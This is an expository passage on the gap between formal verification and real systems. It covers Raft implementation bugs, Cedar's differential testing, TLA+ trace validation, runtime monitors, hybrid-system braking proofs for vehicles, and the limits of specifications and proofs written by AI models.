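The proof establishes only the second inclusion. Engineers can test the first by comparing the code with the model on many runs.

### Bugs in implementations of a proved design

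Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across a group of servers. It divides time into numbered *terms*, and in each term the servers elect at most one leader. The leader adds clients' requests to a log and sends them to the other servers. A log entry is *committed* once a majority of servers have it, and every server carries out the committed entries in order. Raft's core protocol has a machine-checked proof, and hundreds of groups have implemented it from the published description.

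In 2026, TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye reported bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. They work for Antithesis, which sells the testing platform they used, but they published their test program and a detailed bug report. The test sends random commands to three servers while the platform disrupts the network. Each server keeps a running hash of the commands it has executed, so the hashes differ if the servers ever execute different commands.

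The most serious bug they describe is in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. Raft's model treats a server's whole response to a message as one step. To save time, HashiCorp Raft handles *heartbeats*, the empty messages that show a leader is still active, in parallel with other work. A heartbeat can carry a new term number, so the term can change halfway through another operation:

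1. Server A is leader for term 5. The others have elected B for term 6, but A doesn't know this yet.
2. A client sends request X to A, which begins to create a log entry.
3. B's heartbeat arrives and changes A's term number to 6.
4. A labels the entry "term 6" and sends it out.
5. B, the real leader of term 6, puts a different request, Y, at the same position in the log.

Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, because a term has only one leader. The servers therefore don't detect that some hold X and others hold Y, and their data diverge.

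The other two bugs in HashiCorp Raft leave servers stuck. Both are in features that Raft's published model omits, namely sending a snapshot to a server that has fallen behind and handing leadership over on request. By contrast, the study of IronFleet and Verdi, whose proofs cover the code itself, found no protocol mistakes.

### Differential testing in Cedar

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules. When Alice tries to read a list, for example, the application sends her request to Cedar's *authorizer*. The authorizer allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and the production version in Rust. Among other properties, they proved that the model denies every request to which a forbid rule applies,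 and that rules accepted by the model's *validator*, which checks rules before use, never cause a type error.

The developers could have deployed the Lean program, but few programmers know Lean and it has few libraries. They judged that the tools for verifying Rust directly were not yet good enough. The Rust code is longer than the Lean model (15,693 lines compared with 1,673), partly because it includes optimisations, detailed error messages and a parser that the model lacks.

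The developers connect the two with *differential testing*. A program generates random rules, data and requests, runs both versions on them and compares the answers. The Lean authorizer typically takes 6 microseconds per request, so the developers can run millions of comparisons every day.

Most purely random inputs would be useless because the rules would refer to users and attributes that don't exist. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fit it, and then rules and requests about those data. Even so, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just the constant "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%. The old generator's tests had already executed every line of the code under test, so full line coverage did not show that the tests were good.

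Proof and testing found 25 bugs between them:

| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the Lean model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the Lean model with the Rust code | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a text differently |
| Printing rules, reading them back and comparing | 8 | The formatter dropped comments |
| Testing directly that rules accepted by the Rust validator cause no type errors | 3 | The validator ignored some namespaces |

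A disagreement does not show which version is wrong. In one of the ten disagreements found by comparison, the Lean model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In the case of text length, neither version was clearly wrong. The letter "é" is one character but usually two bytes, and the two versions counted different units. The developers decided the feature confused users and removed it.

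Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One could make the validator run forever, and it was found because Lean requires a proof that each function terminates. The tests missed another, in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that tests whether someone belongs to a group, because the generator never produced an input that triggered it.

If n independent random inputs produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on at most about 3/n of the inputs the generator would produce, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 5%. Three million agreements would give a bound of one in a million. But the bound doesn't apply to Cedar's tests, whose inputs are not independent because the testing tool steers towards code it hasn't yet executed. It also doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses deliberately.

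### Matching a log to a model

Differential testing works well when each input has one correct output. In a distributed system, the result also depends on which messages arrive first and which get lost, so one input can have many correct outputs. In *trace validation*, engineers instead record what the system did and check whether the model allows it.

The models are usually written in TLA+, a language for describing a system by its variables, its possible starting states and the *actions* that can change the variables. A program called TLC explores the states a model can reach.

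A log rarely records everything, because some values are too large to write down or are encrypted. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, therefore have TLC fill in what is missing. Let M be the set of behaviours the model allows, and T the set of behaviours that fit the log, with any values at all for whatever the log omits. The log matches if

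M ∩ T ≠ ∅

so at least one way of completing the log must be a behaviour of the model. Requiring T ⊆ M would be too strict, because T also contains completions that make no sense.

One of their examples is two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to make a change together. Suppose there are two databases, A and B, and a coordinator. When a database is ready, it sends "prepared". The coordinator keeps a list of the databases it has heard from and may commit only when both are on it. Suppose the program doesn't log this list, and sometimes doesn't log the step of adding a database to it. The log has four entries:

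1. A sends "prepared".
2. B sends "prepared".
3. The coordinator adds A to its list.
4. The coordinator commits.

After entry 3 the list contains only A, so the model does not allow entry 4. TLC may insert an unlogged "add" step. Adding A again changes nothing, but adding B is possible because B has sent its message:

| Step | Source | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A sends "prepared" | log | empty |
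| B sends "prepared" | log | empty |
| Coordinator adds A | log | A |
| Coordinator adds B | inferred | A, B |
| Coordinator commits | log | A, B |

The log therefore matches. The missing step could also have come before entry 3, but one valid completion is enough.

Suppose a programmer replaces the list with a counter. A sends "prepared", gets no reply in time and sends it again. The coordinator counts two messages and commits, although B was never ready. TLC cannot insert the step "add B" because B has sent nothing, so the log doesn't match the model. Cirstea and colleagues found that trace validation reliably detects this mistake. But if the log could also omit B's "prepared" message, TLC could infer that B had sent it and accept the faulty run.

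Leaving more information out of the log also makes the search longer. For a run of two-phase commit with 16 databases, TLC explored 91 states when the log contained everything, but about 557,000 when it contained only event names, even with the faster of two search methods.

A match between the log and the model shows only that the model allows that one run, as far as the log records it. When they don't match, the fault may be in the code, the model or the logging. Cirstea and colleagues found several kinds of mismatch in a program that detects when every computer in a network has finished its work. The program let a computer send a message to itself, which the model ruled out, and changing either the program or the model would have resolved this. The computers also kept passing messages after the work was finished, which was a bug in the program.

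### Microsoft's success and MongoDB's difficulties

Microsoft applied trace validation to its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform for services that must keep tamper-proof records. CCF uses a heavily modified version of Raft, so Raft's proof doesn't apply to it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a TLA+ model of the existing C++ code and added 15 logging statements to the code. The logs don't record lost messages, so TLC may insert message losses before any logged step.

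The work exposed six serious bugs in the protocol, and the team fixed them before they affected any customers. Five could have made the servers' data inconsistent, and the sixth could have left the service permanently stuck.

One of the six bugs affected elections held while the group of servers is changing. Suppose the old group is A, B, C and the new one is C, D, E, F, G. A leader should need a majority in each group, but CCF counted votes across all seven servers as a single group. D could then win with the votes of D, E, F and G, none of which is in the old group. Meanwhile A, which has not yet received the change, could win the same term with votes from A and B. TLC found this bug by exploring the model for 48 hours on a 128-core machine. The bug had caused no harm because the operators had always added or removed one server at a time.

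A mismatch between the model and the code led the team to another bug. When a follower rejected a message, the code could lower the leader's record of how much that follower had confirmed, but the model left this record unchanged. The team changed one line of the model to match the code. A simulation of the corrected model then found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader wrongly treated entries as committed, and a test confirmed that the real code could do this too. Checking the original model would not have revealed the bug, because that model lacked it.

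A third bug had already occurred during CCF's ordinary tests, but their checks were too weak to detect it. Trace validation caught it because it compares every logged step with the model. Setting up trace validation for this model took about two engineer-months, and it now runs automatically as the code changes. The model also had errors that were not in the code and needed to be fixed.

MongoDB, a database company, had less success with an earlier attempt. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes how the team added logging to check the database against a 345-line TLA+ model of how its servers share information about committed data. They ran 423 existing tests and collected 42,262 events, but 120 of the tests failed because they were incompatible with the logging. The model was also too simple, because its servers elect a leader instantly. The script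 that assembled the logs assumed that two servers never act as leader at once, though in the real system they can. The team concluded that checking further models this way would take too much work. Howard and colleagues note that the attempt found one non-trivial bug, and attribute part of the difficulty to not letting TLC infer missing information.

Davis and colleagues succeeded with the opposite approach, generating test cases from a TLA+ model and running them on the code. They applied it to a separate product, which synchronises data between devices. The method suited this product because the product's merging algorithm gives a definite result for each input. They used the method to keep two implementations, written in different programming languages, in agreement with the model.

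### Grading models that an AI writes

Writing a model of an existing system can take experts months or years. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test whether AI can do it. Their benchmark has eleven real systems, including a simple lock from an operating system and the Raft code in etcd, a widely used data store. An AI model reads the source code and writes a TLA+ model, which the benchmark grades in four ways:

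- **Syntax:** whether the TLA+ is valid.
- **Execution:** how many of the model's actions TLC can run without errors.
- **Conformance:** how many of the actions logged by the real system the model reproduces correctly.
- **Properties:** how many expected properties hold in the model, such as "two threads never hold the lock at once".

The real system's logs serve as the standard, so no expert has to write a reference model. For the lock, all the AI models tested in mid-2025 reached at least 80% conformance. For etcd's Raft code, the highest conformance was 15.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4 reached using a tool that translates the code statement by statement.

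The same model of etcd satisfied 92.3% of the expected properties. A formal model can therefore have nearly all the right properties while describing little of what the system does, and we would learn little about the system from proving them. Cheng and colleagues also saw AI models imitate well-known textbook models and leave out details specific to the code.

These scores are out of date. According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), an AI agent called Specula now scores about as high as the benchmark allows on its current tasks.

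### A restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026), a later study by the same author, applied the same kind of grading to software in daily use. It examined the payment system that Claude models had written for Dubray's own restaurant. The till, the card terminal and the payment processor must agree on whether a customer has paid, even when messages get lost.

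Dubray ran the unmodified payment code through 23 scenarios against an emulator of the payment processor and recorded 101 *windows*, each made up of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. A specification passes a window if it gives exactly the recorded result. Dubray's hand-built specification passed all 101. When he deleted either of its two subtlest rules, it failed exactly the three windows that depended on that rule, so the windows can expose such omissions.

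Seven AI models then wrote specifications from the source code in three formats, making five attempts in each, 105 in all. The formats were a plain JavaScript function, a more elaborate JavaScript pattern that Dubray had invented, and TLA+. Claude Fable 5 passed every window in every format. The plain function scored best or tied for best with every model, with average scores from 87.7% to 100%, compared with 34.5% to 100% for TLA+.

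Part of TLA+'s lower score came from the grading. People who write TLA+ models usually disable an action that would have no effect, but the test required every action to produce a next state. On the windows that the test could grade, the Claude models' TLA+ specifications scored 97% to 100%.

Dubray also used TLC to explore a model of the payment code, the processor and their possible failures. The main paths were correct, but the audit found seven gaps in how the code handled failures. In the most serious, a staff member cancels a payment while the till's request to create it is still on its way. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet, so the payment appears afterwards and the customer can still tap a card. The processor then charges the customer, while the till shows the sale as cancelled and keeps no record that could be used to recover. Dubray reproduced this with the real code and the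 emulator.

These checks could not detect one further error. If the till sends the same request twice, the processor replies with an error that identifies the existing payment. The code and the emulator were both written to use an identifier in a certain field, but the processor's real test service put it in a link instead, so the code that should recover from a duplicate request would never have run. A single request to the real test service revealed the mistake. Comparing the code with the emulator could not have revealed it, because both came from the same project and contained the same mistake.

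Claude models also did the auditing, built the formal models and wrote the repair, so they may all share other mistakes. Dubray acknowledges this and calls for independent replication.

### Monitoring Signal and WhatsApp

A *runtime monitor* compares a running system with its model. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Naska and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web with a program called SpecMon. SpecMon's models consist of rules that Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, can also read. A rule might allow an app that holds x to compute the hash of x. When the app calls its hash function on x and gets y, SpecMon applies the rule and continues with y as the hash of x. If no rule allows an event, SpecMon reports a violation.

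For Signal, whose code is public, the researchers added logging to the cryptographic library. WhatsApp's code is not public, so they used the Chrome browser's developer tools to intercept the app's calls to cryptographic and network functions. Developing the WhatsApp model, adding the logging and running the experiments took three person-weeks. They used Tamarin to prove authentication and the secrecy of the first shared key for both models, under stated conditions about which keys an attacker has stolen.

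SpecMon accepted the main recorded runs of both apps, which contained 995 logged send and receive events for Signal and 418 for WhatsApp, though these events do not necessarily correspond to separate chat messages. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had corrected the models until they fitted the apps' logs. An early version of the Signal model, for example, lacked a key update that the app performs before its first message. For WhatsApp, the match shows that the proofs are about a model that fits what the app did in those runs. It cannot show that the app behaves as its designers intended, because the model came from the app's own behaviour.

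Monitoring also revealed an undocumented difference between the apps. Signal sends read receipts through the same encryption as messages, and a receipt can trigger the exchange of new random values that lets a conversation recover after an attacker has stolen its keys. WhatsApp handles read receipts separately, so it makes these exchanges less often. Signal may recover sooner, but the researchers do not demonstrate an attack or conclude that WhatsApp is less secure.

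In tests with deliberately introduced faults, SpecMon detected when an app skipped a signature check and when it leaked a secret key in an extra message or an added field. It did not detect a key hidden in the text of a chat message, because the model treats that text as arbitrary data.

SpecMon cannot detect anything that the logging misses, such as data sent through an uninstrumented function or information leaked through timing. It checks that each message the app sends is allowed, but not that the app sends all the messages it should. It also cannot detect whether the app's random numbers are predictable. Monitoring covers only the runs it observes, though these are runs of the real apps, while the proof about libsignal's binary covers every run of a small test program.

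The model used for monitoring differs slightly from the one used for proof. SpecMon needs exact message formats, which would make Tamarin's proofs too slow, so the researchers simplify the model before the proof. They justify most of these simplifications informally.

Said and colleagues use SpecMon for development, testing and auditing. It added about 0.3 milliseconds to the 2.8 milliseconds that Signal Desktop takes to prepare a message, so speed would probably not prevent its use in production. False alarms might prevent it, because SpecMon would also reject correct behaviour that the model leaves out, and stopping the app each time would annoy users. Stopping the software in a moving vehicle could be dangerous, so a monitor there also needs a safe fallback action.

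## Can a proof about a controller guarantee physical behaviour?

If a car's controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between decisions. A model of the program alone leaves out this movement. To prove that the car won't hit anything, we need a *hybrid system* model, which includes both the program's decisions and the car's motion between them.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes one way to write such models. A *hybrid program* contains assignments and tests, like an ordinary program, and also differential equations, which state how fast quantities change. For example, x′ = v means that the position x changes at the rate v. A hybrid program can also leave choices open, such as whether another driver brakes. Theorems about hybrid programs often have the form

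P → [α] Q

This works like a Hoare triple with precondition P and postcondition Q, but the program α can include physical motion. The motion may stop at any moment, so Q has to be true throughout. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, to verify models of ground robots, railways and an aircraft collision avoidance system.

### Braking for an obstacle

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a model robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Their robot drives along curves, but a car on a straight road is enough to explain the method. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking power, A the greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The model repeats two steps:

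1. The controller brakes, setting the acceleration a to −b. If d is greater than a "safe distance", it may instead accelerate, setting a to A. A stopped car may also stay where it is.
2. For at most ε seconds, the car moves according to d′ = −v and v′ = a, without rolling backwards.

Take v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. The worst case is that the car accelerates for a full cycle before it starts to brake. It then covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 · 5) = 40.8 m, so the safe distance is about 42.8 m. In general it is

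v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the 40 m the car needs to stop from 20 m/s. The second adds 2.8 m because the controller runs only ten times a second.

The proof uses the invariant d > v²/(2b), which means that the car always has room to stop. During braking, d falls at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) also falls at the rate v, because its derivative is 2v · (−b)/(2b) = −v. The margin between them therefore stays the same. If the car accelerates, the test in step 1 ensures that it will still have room to stop at the end of the cycle. The theorem is

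d > v²/(2b) → [car] d > 0

It holds for all positive values of b and ε, so engineers can insert the numbers for their own vehicle. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions with weaker assumptions. If the obstacle may be a pedestrian walking at up to 1.5 m/s, the safe distance grows to 49.0 m. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because it excludes collisions only while the car is moving. The pedestrian could still walk into a stopped car. If the measured position may be wrong by a metre, the car has to stay a metre further away.

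A car that never moves would satisfy all these theorems. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that their robot can reach a goal and cross an intersection. They had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at the intersection, because the robot could not cross if that vehicle stopped there permanently.

### The same car on a wet road

Suppose rain halves the braking power to 2.5 m/s², and the car starts to brake 42.8 m from the obstacle. Its speed on reaching the obstacle is

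√(20² − 2 · 2.5 · 42.8) ≈ 13.6 m/s

or about 49 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it is about cars that brake at 5 m/s², so it no longer guarantees anything about this one. As with the thrust reversers at Warsaw, the software met its specification and an assumption about the physical world was false.

Engineers could set b to 2.5 without proving anything new. The safe distance would then be 83.6 m, and the car would have to keep that distance in dry weather too, unless it could detect how slippery the road was. Lower values of b cover worse conditions but require even longer distances, and no positive value covers total brake failure.

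### Deriving a monitor from the proof

A runtime monitor could instead check the model's assumptions while the car is driving. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that generates such a monitor from the verified model and proves the monitor correct.

It is not obvious what the monitor should check. The condition d > 0 becomes false only when the car hits the obstacle. Checking the invariant is also too late, because once it is false the car can't stop in time. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain each change between two consecutive measurements. In logical notation, with old values x and new values x⁺, the question is whether

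⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

which means that at least one run of α leads from x to x⁺. This is hard to evaluate in a moving car, since α contains differential equations and open choices. KeYmaera X therefore transforms it in advance, by proof steps, into plain arithmetic that implies it. For the car, the result would be roughly

- a = −b, or a = A and d is greater than the safe distance
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, v⁺ = v + at, and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2

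where t is the time between the measurements. The first line gives a *controller monitor*, which checks each decision before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden one with braking. Together the two lines give a *model monitor*, which also checks how the car actually moved.

On the wet road, the model predicts that the car will slow to 19.5 m/s after a tenth of a second of braking, but it slows only to 19.75 m/s. The model monitor detects the discrepancy at once. By then the car is 40.8 m from the obstacle and needs 78 m to stop, so the warning comes too late.

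Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor* to intervene earlier. Before a decision takes effect, the monitor checks whether the invariant would still hold at the end of the cycle if the motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. It needs this limit because no controller can be safe against unlimited deviation. A margin for one cycle does not help on a road that stays wet, because the braking falls short in every cycle. The controller must then plan with a lower b from the start.

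The safety theorem applies to the actual run until the observed motion stops fitting the model. After that, braking is probably still the best response, but it is guaranteed to work only if the deviation stays within the bound the engineers planned for.

Real measurements never match the equations exactly, so a monitor has to allow for errors. Mitsch and Platzer can include sensor error in the model, and the monitor then checks whether any true value within the error range would explain the reading. This tolerance can hide faults. If speed readings may be off by 0.2 m/s, a monitor that compares only consecutive readings will accept a drop of 0.25 m/s between them where the model predicts 0.5 m/s, no matter how often this happens. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

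### From the model to machine code

The car's model uses exact real numbers and leaves choices open, which a processor can't do directly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that turns a verified model into machine code:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe and generates the monitors. They surround an unverified controller, together with a verified fallback such as stopping.
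2. A proof in Isabelle justifies replacing each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers that enclose it. A sum that is too large becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping around. If the numbers are too imprecise to decide whether an action is safe, the program uses the fallback.
3. The verified CakeML compiler translates the resulting program into machine code.

Under the final theorem, the system stays safe as long as the program reports no violation of the physical model and doesn't run out of memory. Users still have to trust, among other things, the cores of two proof assistants, some definitions translated by hand between them, and the solver for real arithmetic. The theorem also assumes that the sensors and motors do what their drivers report, and that the unverified controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory.

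Bohrer and colleagues tested the method on a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s, which made a decision every 180 to 220 milliseconds. The robot drove towards an obstacle from 75 cm away. In one test, they programmed the unverified controller to switch to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

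When reality departs from the physical model, the verified program reports the violation and exits its control loop, leaving unverified code to make a best-effort response. The researchers triggered such violations in simulation with large sensor errors and with an obstacle programmed to drive at the robot.

### Guarding a learned controller

VeriPhy's fallback resembles an older design called *Simplex*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simpler controller can keep it safe, and a monitor selects which one is in control. Nobody has to verify the high-performance controller, so it can be a neural network.

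The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For the car, recovery is possible from states with d > v²/(2b). For a controller that steers a system back to a target state, engineers call the set of states it can recover from the *region of attraction*. They often can't calculate this region exactly, and if they use a smaller one to be safe, the monitor interrupts the better controller more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving the monitor several backup controllers to choose from, depending on the situation. They tested the design on a path-following robot, in simulation and on physical hardware. It kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when a neural network trained to imitate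 another controller was driving.

Nesti and colleagues also deal with the memory assumption that VeriPhy leaves open. They run the neural network under Linux and the safety functions in a separate system on the same chip, and a small program called a hypervisor keeps the two apart. This setup also helps when the network's answer arrives too late to meet the assumption that the controller decides at least every ε seconds. The simple controller then takes over.

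They applied the design to a balancing pendulum and a small rover, where it handled failures of the neural controller in both cases. The pendulum's equations are simple enough that a region of attraction can be calculated from them. For the rover, they judged it too difficult to write equations that include every unsafe situation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead. These limits may well be sensible, but they do not have the same mathematical support.

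Another option is to prove something about the learned part itself. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, trains a neural network to act as a *certificate*, a function with the same role as v²/(2b) in the braking proof. The network learns from sample runs, and a solver then checks the required conditions for the whole model. The method can also produce a controller as well as the certificate. This is useful when nobody can find a formula by hand, but the proof is again about a model. For realistic systems with many learned parts, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers complete verification still infeasible and recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and partial proofs.

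An AI model can also write an ordinary controller. Wei and colleagues had one write Java controllers, including one meant to keep an autonomous underwater vehicle from colliding. This controller has four operating modes and 13 rules for switching between them. The proofs cover this control logic, including that the controller can never get stuck. They don't model the vehicle's motion with differential equations, so they can't show that the vehicle turns away in time.

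### How often does real driving software fit its model?

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied these ideas to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Autoware's controller calculates how to steer and accelerate towards the next point on a planned route. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified model of a car stays close to its intended path and reaches that point at roughly the right speed. He did not verify the controller's code, but he checked recorded runs of the real software against the model's conditions, much as engineers check a server's logs against a TLA+ model.

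The recordings came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each run on a simple simulator and on AWSIM, which models the car's physics in more detail. Ishii divided them into about 2,700 and 2,000 short stretches. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the model and reached the point | 83.9% | 77.3% |
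| Fitted the model but missed the point | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the model but reached the point | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Left the model and missed the point | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Every stretch that fitted the model reached its point, with this and every other tolerance Ishii tried. This is partly an empirical finding, because the theorem shows only that some permitted sequence of commands reaches the point, not that Autoware will choose it. But the guarantee did not apply to about 16% of the stretches on the simple simulator and 23% on AWSIM. With a tolerance of 5 cm, only 44% of the AWSIM stretches both fitted the model and reached the point.

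These figures may be somewhat too favourable, because the table leaves out 7 tasks on the simple simulator and 19 on AWSIM that failed without producing a log. The monitoring also happened after the runs, so it could not have prevented a mistake. The theorem covers only whether the car follows its planned route, so a car that hit a pedestrian on that route could still satisfy it.

### What does it mean to see a pedestrian?

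The braking proof takes the distance d as given. In a real car, d comes from cameras and other sensors, often through a neural network that decides what they show. We would like to prove that

for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, the network reports one

The conclusion is easy to formalise, but "x shows a pedestrian" has no agreed formal definition. A definition would have to specify whether a person half hidden by a van, a reflection in a shop window or a child in a costume counts. People can label examples, but those labels don't determine whether a new image shows a pedestrian.

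Some related properties do have exact definitions. Nesti and colleagues point out that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. For a particular photograph, one can try to prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. Such a proof covers only images almost identical to one that somebody has already labelled, so it may not cover a photograph of the same pedestrian a second later, which may differ in most of its pixels.

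A missed pedestrian is also harder to detect than a wet road. On a wet road, the measured speed differs from the model's prediction. If the network never reports the pedestrian, the measurements are consistent with an empty road, so a monitor that compares them with the model finds no mismatch. If the network first reports the pedestrian at 20 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s will still be moving at about 14 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian, even on a dry road with perfect brakes.

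Taking more readings doesn't necessarily help, because a sensor's misses may not be independent. The distance sensor on Bohrer and colleagues' robot detects about 94% of obstacles. If its misses were independent, it would miss the same obstacle three times in a row only about once in 4,600 attempts, but a surface that reflects the laser badly may be invisible every time. Two copies of one neural network can also fail together in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception by having a learned component and a safety component work together.

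The problem is easier if the theorem doesn't refer to pedestrians. The theorem of Mitsch and colleagues needs only the nearest point of any obstacle, which radar or a laser scanner can measure without recognising what the object is. "There is something solid 30 m ahead" is much easier to define and test than "there is a pedestrian 30 m ahead". However, a car that can't distinguish a person from a lamp post must assume either that every obstacle might move into the road, which would make the car very slow, or that no obstacle will, including pedestrians.

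The braking formula does at least show how far away the car must be able to detect obstacles. At 20 m/s, it must detect every stationary obstacle within 42.8 m, but at 10 m/s, 11.4 m is enough. One of Mitsch and colleagues' models requires the robot to be able to stop within the area it can observe. In fog where the sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 12 m away, a car following this rule could drive at 10 m/s but not at 20 m/s. Engineers would still have to establish the 12 m range by testing.

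## What changes when an AI writes the code, the specification and the proof?

For decades, proofs were the most laborious part of verification. According to ImperialViolet, the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and implementing the kernel. Language models have now made many proofs much less work to produce, which leaves the specification and the trusted parts as the main work. They also create a new risk, because a model that misinterprets a request can put the same mistake into both the code and the specification, and the proof then succeeds despite the mistake.

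### Strong theorems in twenty minutes

Adam Langley, who writes ImperialViolet, asked language models to prove four properties of the function that builds decoding tables in his Zstandard decompressor. Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

The hardest property to see is that, for each symbol and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that target. In Langley's example, the table has 16 states, numbered from 0, and the symbol B has five of them:

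| B's state | States it can lead to |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 0 to 1 |
| 15 | 2 to 3 |

The five ranges cover all 16 states without overlapping. A fast decoder depends on this property.

Langley confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean compile an unfinished proof. The models had to change his code before proving it, because he had written much of it in a step-by-step style that is harder to reason about in Lean. He also tried to prove that optimised assembly code matched Lean functions, but succeeded only for tiny functions.

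Larger systems can settle harder tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which divides a proof among many copies of an off-the-shelf AI model. On a benchmark of 600 industrial verification tasks, it proved 588 statements and disproved 9. In an earlier study, general-purpose models had proved less than 2%.

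Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that easily produced proofs are a stronger basis for trust than tests. He imagines an AI rewriting a library for secure connections so that its running time depends on the secret key. Tests miss the leak, but trying to prove constant running time would expose it. This works only if somebody has specified constant running time and the formal semantics represents time, which many formal semantics do not.

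Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that engineers also lack ways to combine proofs. Verified systems are still mostly isolated from one another, so an abundance of proofs will not by itself produce trustworthy larger systems.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for simple problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs were well formed and terminated, but it had proved nothing general about their answers.

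The model probably left out the postcondition because it imitated the example in the method's prompt, which has none either, and not to deceive anyone. Most of the programs were also right, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. But users could infer little from the word "verified" about whether the answers were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. This figure is less informative because a postcondition written directly into the program can be just as meaningful.

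Their own system requires such a reference in every proof. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from weak specifications, and others from errors in translation or testing.

A correct program can have a faulty specification too. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their preconditions and postconditions.

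*Vericoding* means generating code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) inspected a small random sample of successful results and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their original language. The models being tested did not write these specifications, so separating specification writing from code and proof generation had not made the specifications reliable.

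### When code and specification share a mistake

If a model misinterprets the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list as a request to delete every copy of any repeated number, it may write code that does this, a specification that requires it, and a valid proof that the code meets the specification.

Suppose an author misreads 10% of requests, always in the same way. If two authors make independent mistakes, one writing the code and the other the specification, then

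- both misread the request in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and the proof succeeds
- exactly one misreads it in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, and the proof fails, which reveals the problem

If a single misreading determines both the code and the specification, they are wrong together in 10% of cases, and no proof fails.

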